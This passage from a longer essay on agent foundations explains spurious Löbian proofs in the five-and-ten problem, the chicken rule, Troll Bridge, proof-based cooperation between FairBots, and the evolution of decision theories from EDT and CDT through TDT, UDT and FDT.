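7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof and takes the five.

Because the agent has limited time, a rigorous version of the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch proved one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

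Everything the system has proved is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof, because the agent rejects the ten because of a sentence that is true only because of that rejection. Thinking for longer does not help, and the agent never sees what would have happened if it had taken the ten.

### Search order and proof length

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent takes the five when it finds a certain kind of proof and takes the ten only by default. A less biased agent would look for any proof that gives a payoff for each action, and choose the action with the higher payoff. Its choice would then depend on which proofs it tried first. If it tried short proofs first, it would soon find the natural one, in which the five yields 5 and the ten yields 10, and take the ten.

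Searching for short proofs first is not always safe. Benja Fallenstein first noticed the danger of spurious proofs, and LessWrong contributor cousin_it (2012) gave a formal example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Early versions of UDT (updateless decision theory) chose actions by searching for proofs. In the example, a separate routine looks for a proof that an action worth 5 is the best available, even though another is worth 10. It gives the proof to the agent, which checks that the proof is valid before acting on it. The agent would act on this proof if the routine found it, which would make the proof's conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

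Suppose that the universe performs a long calculation before paying out the 10. The natural proof has to trace the whole calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it, because the agent never takes the action that triggers it. The spurious proof can therefore be much shorter, and an agent that tries short proofs first will find it first. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might make the right choice, but it would still do so because of a spurious proof.

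*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that knowledge of the search order matters too. It considers an agent that looks for a separate payoff for each action. If this agent can prove that it takes the five, it can prove that it does not take the ten, and therefore that the ten yields 0. To complete the Löbian argument, it must also show that it will therefore take the five, which requires knowing that it will find the proof that the ten yields 0 before any proof that the ten yields something else. If the argument worked regardless of search order, the agent could also use it to prove that it takes the ten, and the system would be inconsistent.

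Benson-Tilsen then analysed a simplified agent with access to an imaginary device that always correctly reports whether a sentence has a proof. For each action, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that is provable, then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it checks first for each action.

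Suppose the agent first asks whether the five yields 5 and whether the ten yields 0. It then takes the five, by Benson-Tilsen's theorem. If its first question about the ten is instead whether it yields 10, it takes the ten. The first question matters because an agent that can prove it will not take an action can prove every possible payoff for that action, so it records whichever payoff it asks about first. If that payoff is low, the agent has a reason to avoid the action, and its belief that it will not take the action becomes self-fulfilling.

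### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair in which the agent, before it looks for payoffs, searches for proofs that it will not take some particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once.

The agent never has to carry out this threat if its formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. If the agent found a proof that it would not take the ten, it would take the ten, and the system would have proved something false. No such proof can exist in a sound system, so the agent cannot use one to prove that the ten yields 0. It goes on to find the real payoffs and takes the ten. Researchers call this strategy "playing chicken with the universe", after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

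An agent can achieve the same thing by considering outcomes from best to worst. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that does this and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. In the five-and-ten problem, it first tries to prove that taking the five yields 10. It could prove this only if it could prove that it does not take the five, but then it would take the five, which is a contradiction. So it finds no such proof. It then proves that taking the ten yields 10, and takes the ten.

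In Benson-Tilsen's model, playing chicken is the only search strategy that guarantees the best available payoff, whatever the payoffs are. This supports playing chicken more strongly than a correct answer to one puzzle would. But the model is narrow. The agent reasons only by deduction and has the imaginary device, and the universe responds only to what the agent does.

Benson-Tilsen still found the strategy unsatisfactory, because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. An agent able to edit its own program might not keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious probabilistic version is to take any action whose probability is zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the probability from zero to something infinitely small.

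The strategy also protects only an agent's reasoning about its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", although "High" and "Medium" would lead to better outcomes. Someone who uses the proof-based method to evaluate this program's options can prove that it never outputs "Medium", and therefore that if it did, the best possible outcome would result. The method may then recommend "Medium", even though "High" is better. Playing chicken cannot prevent this, because the program under evaluation does not use that strategy. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" something else, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

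### Uncertainty and exploration

An agent that reasons with probabilities meets the same difficulty in another form. To evaluate the ten, it would normally calculate the probability of each payoff given that it takes the ten. But if it is certain that it will take the five, this probability is

P(payoff | ten) = P(payoff and ten) / P(ten) = 0/0

which has no value. One natural reply is that no real machine can be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. That makes the probabilities well defined, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that it does not make them sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects that if it goes right, it will be malfunctioning and will probably do other harmful things as well. That is a bad reason for always going left. Uncertainty about the situation does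 not help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the usual spurious proof about that 95%.

The agent can instead occasionally try each action at random. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration, after the small probability ε of a random action. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem many times will sometimes take the ten, receive 10 and learn from it. The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case that is irrelevant to its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is a rule that the agent does something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. This rule is a probabilistic version of playing chicken.

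Random trials show what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think one anomaly is worth punishing, so the agent gains from stealing. But if the agent concluded that it should steal whenever it could, the interviewer would see this in the code and would not hire it.

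*An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out that exploration also fails if a predictor cannot tell when the agent is exploring. The agent then learns what an action yields when the predictor did not expect it, but not what it would yield if the predictor had expected it. The paper suggests exploring only at an early stage of the agent's reasoning.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* restates the five-and-ten problem for an agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Even with this method, the agent is not guaranteed to learn to take the ten, because without exploration it has no direct evidence about the actions it avoids.

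### Troll Bridge

Agents that take the ten by playing chicken fail the Troll Bridge problem. In this problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying put, and −10 if the troll blows up the bridge, which it does if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and the agent's formal system is inconsistent. Almost everyone believes Peano arithmetic is consistent, so an agent that uses it could cross safely.

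Suppose that the agent takes whichever action has the highest payoff it can prove. It reasons as follows.

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I can prove that staying yields 0. I would therefore cross only if I had also proved that crossing yields at least 0.
3. I would then have proved two different payoffs for crossing. Since the formal system can also confirm that I cross, it proves that two different numbers are equal. It is inconsistent.
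4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10.

By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10, so the agent does not cross. The argument is the same type as in the five-and-ten problem, except that here the agent never proves that it will not cross. It treats crossing as evidence that its own reasoning has failed.

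One can defend the refusal to cross, because an agent that acts only on proof cannot prove that its formal system is consistent, and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, which goes further than admitting ignorance.

This certainty is harder to defend in an agent that weighs probabilities. Suppose such an agent crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of 0 (the chicken rule), and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If it were provable that crossing yields −10, the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, so crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10, and the agent assigns this a probability of 1. It would refuse to cross even if it would lose only a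 millionth of a point in the explosion and still gain 10 from a safe crossing. A sensible agent would consider how likely its logic is to be inconsistent and accept such a tiny risk.

Random exploration does not protect the agent if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely many times, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a problem with a similar structure. One action pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the alternative pays 5. The problem is meant as a counterexample to a conjecture by Garrabrant that tied logical counterfactuals to the length of proofs. The post defends the intuition that the bad outcome is not a genuine consequence of the action, against the objection that the case is too strange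 for our intuitions to be reliable. That objection has some force, because although everyone agrees that the agent in the five-and-ten problem should take the ten-dollar bill, people have less reason to trust their judgement about an agent whose action is supposed to reveal whether arithmetic is consistent.

### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem is also useful, because it allows programs that can read each other's source code to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version used here, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

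The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it. But as Critch observed, adding an irrelevant comment to one of two identical copies makes them defect against each other. A program might instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that rely on proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If the formal system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because it would be consistent for both to cooperate, but also seems consistent for both to find no proof and defect.

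Vladimir Slepnev discovered that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so □A → B.
2. By the same reasoning, □B → A.
3. If the combined sentence A ∧ B is provable, then so are A and B separately. By steps 1 and 2, both are then true. So □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
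4. By Löb's theorem, A ∧ B is provable. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The argument leads to cooperation because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. A program with the opposite rule would defect if it could prove that its opponent defects, and cooperate otherwise. By the same theorem, two copies of that program would defect against each other.

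FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages, and many cooperate even when they use different formal systems. They also don't need unlimited time, because a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length behaves the same way if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could safely defect and get a payoff of 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this weakness. PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent provably cooperates with PrudentBot and provably defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against the unconditional cooperator, and is as hard to exploit as FairBot.

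For the second test, PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Otherwise it could not cooperate with itself. Showing that PrudentBot defects against a program that always defects requires showing that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the program cooperates. This requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

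Barasz and colleagues proved results about a class of such programs, whose behaviour depends only on what is provable about their opponents' actions. They also showed how to calculate mechanically what any two programs in the class will do when they meet, and two of them wrote software that checked the results. But they ran into several obstacles when they tried to define a best program within the class. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation of FairBot's cooperation to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

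FairBot and the five-dollar agent each make a sentence true by acting on a proof of it. FairBot looks for a proof of what its opponent actually does, so it learns what it needs to know if the proof is sound. The five-dollar agent, however, looks for a proof about an action it may not take, and a logical implication doesn't reliably show what would happen if it took that action.

### The search for logical counterfactuals

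The agent needs a reliable logical counterfactual about the bill it does not take. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two ways to formalize this. One is the proof-based method, and the other uses a dependency graph in which the agent's algorithm is a single node. To evaluate an action, the agent sets that node to the action and works out the effects on the rest of the graph. If a copy of the agent depends on the same node, the copy's action changes too.

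The graph is difficult to construct. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm elsewhere in the world, even if it were disguised or rewritten in another programming language. It would also have to represent partial connections, such as an opponent that matches its action 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Programs that never refer to the agent but whose behaviour is correlated with its own are harder still. Soares and Fallenstein concluded in 2015 that neither method was satisfactory, and were not sure that a satisfactory one existed.

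Philosophers have a related problem with counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose first part is impossible. On the orthodox view, all counterpossibles are true. That would make them useless for decisions, because every action the agent does not take would lead to every outcome. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny, 2018) argues against this view with examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually halts, or whether an arbitrary sentence of logic is valid. Yet it is true that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too, and it is false that arithmetical truth would then also be decidable. Such examples suggest that some counterpossibles are meaningful, but an agent would still need a way to evaluate those about its own program.

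The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that agents need to suppose anything impossible. He discusses functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Its proponents ask the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood about that procedure, but do not explain how to calculate what would follow. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain action. Such agents are possible, even if they do not follow the theory. This avoids the contradiction, but his proposal still needs an account of what else would be different if the agent were of that kind, including what its copies would do.

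There still appears to be no accepted account of logical counterfactuals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a definition of equilibrium for embedded agents whose policies may depend on one another. Under this definition, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But the definition assumes a "commonly agreed upon method" for evaluating counterfactuals, and the theorist has to specify how the agents' policies are related.

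*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent that can change itself will keep its important properties. Earlier research on this question used agents that had to prove their actions acceptable. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle, because such an agent cannot in general prove that whatever its own system proves is true. The paper sketches results for agents that maximize expected payoff instead. This may avoid the obstacle, but Troll Bridge shows that probabilities alone do not remove the problem of counterfactuals.

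### Comparison with the Yale shooting problem

Like the earlier parallels, this comparison is an inference. The two failures seem at first to be opposites. In the Yale story, the logic concludes too little, because Fred dies in only one of the two minimal models. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent proves a misleading conditional and acts on it. Whether the gun is loaded does not depend on what a logician can prove, and anyone could check by looking. The agent's proof, however, leads it to take an action that makes the conditional true.

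Both puzzles nevertheless require deciding what to hold fixed. If someone waits, the gun should stay loaded. If the agent supposes that it takes the ten, it should keep the universe's payout rule but drop the fact that it takes the five. Classical implication keeps every fact about the agent's program, including those that contradict the supposition, and anything follows from a contradiction.

Troll Bridge resembles the Yale shooting problem even more closely. The model in which Fred survives arises when one assumes that he stays alive and infers that the gun became unloaded beforehand. In Troll Bridge, the agent assumes that it crosses and infers that its logic was inconsistent all along. In both cases, an assumption about a later event changes an earlier condition that should have stayed fixed. Several repairs to the Yale problem prevent this by stating causes explicitly or by letting rules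 work in only one direction.

However, a ban on backward inference would not be enough for embedded agents. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, neither player's move causes the other's. A purely causal rule would therefore exclude both the bad inference about the bridge and the inference that Soares and Fallenstein want the agent to make about its copy. The shooting story does not raise this difficulty because it contains no copy of the person who fires the gun.

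The five-and-ten problem also has an easy solution that, like Reiter's successor-state axioms, relies on whoever writes the theory to supply information in advance. A theorist could mark the agent's place in the universe program and calculate what any program put there would receive for taking the ten. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives the right answer whenever the outcome depends only on the agent's action, but sets it aside because the aim is to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction. Demski and Garrabrant add that dividing the world into an agent and a universe with a hole for the agent is already "most of the work". The logicians could leave that kind of work to the theorist, but researchers on embedded agency want the agent to find the structure for itself. This makes their problem harder and partly explains why a correct answer to the original puzzle has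 not satisfied them.

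## Decision theories revised one puzzle at a time

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's choice affects only how much money it gets. Other puzzles in agent foundations add someone who can predict the choice, or a second copy of the agent. Philosophers have argued about such puzzles since 1969. Starting in 2009, researchers at MIRI and on the web forum LessWrong answered them with a series of new decision theories.

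A sceptic could call each theory a patch for the latest puzzle, much as Hanks and McDermott complained about special axioms for the shooting story. That criticism is wrong if the revision follows from a principle that also applies to other cases.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this version. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that contains $1,000 and an opaque box B that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and departed. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

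Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action that would be the best news. Formally, it should maximize E(V | a), the expected value of the outcome given that it takes action a. For an agent facing the two boxes, the calculation is:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box.

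Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action with the best effects. It should maximize E(V | do(a)). The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, and means that we set the action to a, change whatever the action causes, and leave everything else as it was. The agent's choice cannot affect what is already in the box. If p is the probability that box B is full, the calculation is:

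- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is, so an agent that follows CDT takes both. The predictor expects this, so the agent usually leaves with only $1,000.

EDT agents do better here, but they do worse in the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In this hypothetical case, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of people with it develop fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and surviving is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes because smoking does no harm, while an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

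The smoking problem has the same probabilities as Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent must therefore treat the two alike, either taking one box and not smoking or taking both boxes and smoking.

Philosophers tried to repair both theories. Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that an agent who knows its own desires already has the evidence that smoking would give it. Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only an action it would still endorse after learning of its choice. With either repair, an EDT agent smokes but also takes both boxes. In 2007 Andy Egan published counterexamples to CDT, and Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, designed a theory to accommodate them while staying as close to CDT as possible. Soares and Fallenstein considered the attempts to patch EDT and CDT largely unsuccessful. Academic philosophers,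 like people on LessWrong, therefore commonly revised theories to fit new cases.

### Timeless decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued that an agent can consistently take one box and smoke. In his argument, a CDT agent is offered two binding contracts. The first takes effect before the predictor makes a prediction and commits her to taking only box B. The second takes effect before any cancer develops and commits her to not smoking. She would accept the first because it greatly raises her chance of getting the million, but refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. The two problems must therefore differ in a way that matters to the decision, even though their probabilities match.

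Yudkowsky attributed the difference to the predictor, who models the agent's reasoning, which a lesion does not do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both display 7336. It makes no sense to imagine one correctly displaying a different answer while the other still displays 7336.

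In timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent therefore chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it carries out. If it imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty, so it takes only box B. Imagining that it smokes doesn't change its estimate of its chance of having the lesion, so it smokes. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

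The prisoner's dilemma adds less support than it seems to, because David Lewis showed in 1979 that playing against a copy is the same decision problem as Newcomb's. But the idea also gives the accepted answer to the smoking lesion problem, which involves no predictor. Soares and Fallenstein say the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at the idea independently. It is unlikely to be just a fix for one puzzle if two people found it separately and it handles cases on which EDT and CDT each fail.

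Other people could not check the theory at first, because Yudkowsky discussed it on LessWrong before publishing an account in 2010. One reader complained that everyone was referring to a document nobody had seen.

### Counterfactual mugging

The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem to 19 March 2009. A reliable predictor, whom LessWrong writers usually call Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Omega explains these rules, tells the agent that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

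We can compare the two policies by their average results before the toss:

- Pay on tails: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

If Omega predicts payers and refusers equally well, paying is the better policy whenever Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

But the agent knows that the coin landed tails, so paying now costs $100 and gains nothing, and CDT and EDT agents refuse. The LessWrong wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that they would have agreed to pay if Omega had asked before the toss. A TDT agent also refuses if it takes account of the toss before choosing an output, because it no longer considers the outcome in which its willingness to pay would earn $10,000.

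Later that year, Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He wrote that he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon, and wanted to combine the forum's ideas with some of his own. In his theory, the agent is a program S that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. S also has a list of programs that the world might be running, some of which call S, and preferences about how those programs run. For each possible output, S works out what would happen in all of these programs if it returned that output on X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

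The agent, S, still considers possible worlds that its input shows it is not in. In counterfactual mugging, the world program has a branch for heads and a branch for tails. What S returns when told "tails" determines whether it loses $100 in the tails branch and, through Omega's prediction, whether it gains $10,000 in the heads branch. S compares the loss with the gain and pays.

Dai used an urn containing five red and five white balls to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. Its score rewards accurate probabilities. Its best first answer is 1/2, and its best answer after one red ball is 4/9, as ordinary Bayesian updating implies, because its answer to the input "one red ball so far" affects its score only if the first ball was red. UDT agrees with ordinary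 updating when nobody predicts the agent, and departs from it only when what the agent would do in one situation affects another.

This agreement is evidence that Dai did more than fit an idea to Nesov's puzzle. The idea also applies to problems about what people can infer from their own existence or from their place among many observers. *Anthropic Decision Theory* uses it on two of these, the Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument.

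Dai left a large gap in the theory, however. To work out what would follow if S returned a certain output, the agent consults a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which nobody knows how to build. He described two open problems: how to reason about unproved mathematics, and how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

### Two labelled copies

In February 2010 Dai found a counterexample to his own theory. In it, Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

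Copy 1 has to work out what its choice implies about copy 2, which runs the same program with a different input.

- Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies choose alike whatever happens, and get nothing.
- Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options then seem to be worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so again they get nothing.

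Dai's correction, UDT1.1, has the agent set its input aside at first. It compares whole policies, which specify an output for every possible input, and only then looks up what the best policy says about the input it received. Here there are four policies:

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies are equally good, but both copies run the same program and so break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the policy in the third row, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. For each policy f, the agent calculates

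EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent uses f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. It finds the policy f* with the highest total and returns f*(X).

Some readers replied that the original UDT could solve the problem if its mathematical intuition happened to be right about the copies. It could, but its designer would have had to work out the best policy already and build it into the intuition. Others thought the tie was the only difficulty. But even if the tie is removed by making both copies prefer the outcome in which copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, the original theory has no clear way to find that outcome, while UDT1.1 selects it immediately.

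*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024), a LessWrong post, explains the fault by comparing the agent's possible situations to players in a game who all want the same result. Suppose two copies get $10 each if both choose A, $5 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If each assumes the other will choose B, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay at $5. The agent is certain to find the $10 outcome only if it compares whole policies.

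The correction can also be justified without this puzzle. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an agent that selects policies can always choose one that imitates an agent that updates on its observations, but an updating agent cannot always imitate one that selects policies. So policy selection never does worse, if we judge the results from before the observations. Philosophers had reached similar ideas in other ways. David Gauthier advocated choosing whole policies in 1994, and Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004.

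Dai had hoped that agents with different programs and preferences could reach a fair result by reasoning about the logical connections between their choices. But in the counterexample, such reasoning failed even for two copies of one agent with the same preferences, so he suspected that the harder problem of agents that differ might have no solution of this kind.

### Functional decision theory

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) to academic philosophers. They wrote its rule in the same notation as its rivals, where x is what the agent has observed:

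- EDT: maximize E(V | a, x)
- CDT: maximize E(V | do(Act = a), x)
- FDT: maximize E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph that shows what depends on what. An FDT agent sets the output of its decision procedure, whereas a CDT agent sets its physical action. A CDT agent uses an observation x to revise its beliefs about the world, while an FDT agent uses x to identify which output it is setting, namely the one its procedure gives on input x.

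Both differences matter in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent refuses to pay because paying would gain it nothing. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows it is safe and paying would only be evidence that it had lost $1,000. Both can foresee that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind.

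An FDT agent pays, because the driver's judgement depends on what the agent's decision procedure would output in the city. If the driver is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers, an agent that would pay loses $10,990 on average, while one that would refuse loses $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a variant of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An FDT agent that sees the million still leaves the $1,000. It calculates that a procedure that takes one box on seeing both full is worth about $990,000, and one that takes both is worth about $11,000. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to the wording, since dying in a desert is vivid and paying the driver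 feels like a moral duty. The theory treats the cases consistently, but it gives an answer that most people reject.

XOR blackmail separates the theories differently. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for money. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay. The letter explains this arrangement.

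An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that the house has no termites if it pays and has them if it refuses. Termites cost far more than the payment, so it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* gives an example in which termites have a probability of 1% and cost $10,000, and the letter asks for $100.

- An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites. It loses 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199 on average.
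- An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when there are termites. It loses 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 on average.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent refuses because paying cannot affect the termites. The FDT agent reasons that the output of its procedure affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites. Eells's defence of EDT does not help here, because an EDT agent that knows its own desires perfectly still pays.

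| Problem | EDT agent | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes one box | takes both | takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | refrains | smokes | smokes |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuses | refuses | pays |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | refuses | refuses | pays |
| XOR blackmail | pays | refuses | refuses |

An FDT agent pays the driver to make the rescue more likely, and refuses the blackmailer because paying would only bring more letters. A simple preference for paying or refusing would not produce the results in the last column.

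XOR blackmail also replaced the smoking lesion problem, a faulty test case that had served as a standard objection to EDT for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares showed that the problem makes sense only if the agent does not know its own desires. It also misrepresents the evidence, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion among them. Yudkowsky and Soares recommended that philosophers abandon the problem.

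### Two ideas or one patch after another

The revisions rest on two ideas. The agent chooses a policy before taking account of its observations, and it treats that choice as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere. Soares and Fallenstein constructed two blackmail cases that show why an agent needs both ideas.

A researcher has a virus that will cost both him and a wealthy AI agent $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident, from studying the agent's source code, that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases it. A version of CDT that selects policies adopts the policy of refusing, so the researcher never releases the virus.

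Now suppose the researcher copied the agent's original code some time ago, and the agent can still modify itself before he decides. If it modified itself to refuse to pay, he could deduce this from the original code and would leave it alone. But causal reasoning treats what the copied code would do as independent of what the agent does now, so even an agent using the policy-selecting version of CDT declines the modification and later pays. It might spend up to $49 million to avoid being modified. To avoid this outcome, the agent has to recognise that the copy will reach the same decision it does.

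Research on decision theory is needed even if an intelligent machine could modify its own theory, because an agent that starts with CDT will not correct all of CDT's faults. A CDT agent that expects to play a prisoner's dilemma against a future copy of itself will modify itself to cooperate. If it can modify itself only after the copying, it won't make this change, because it then regards the copy's choice as independent of its own.

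Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT needs no "ad-hoc adjustments for each new decision problem". The equation stays the same, but the graph changes with each problem. They connect the output of the agent's procedure to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but not to the cancer in the smoking lesion. Those connections determine the answers, and they supplied them from their own understanding of each story. A CDT agent also needs a graph, but Pearl explained how to discover causes from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for logical dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

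They also considered letting the agent imagine that it uses a different decision procedure, so that it would not have to suppose a mathematical falsehood about its own. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem studies the agent's actual procedure, so the agent would also have to imagine her prediction changing, which requires the same missing information. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about the consequences of conjectures that may turn out to be false.

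The charge of patching is therefore partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares did not tailor their rule to each puzzle, but someone still has to draw a separate graph for each one. In a simple story, anyone can see that a predictor models the agent and a lesion does not. An agent that had to draw its own graph of a complicated world would have no theory to guide it.

### What the proponents call unresolved

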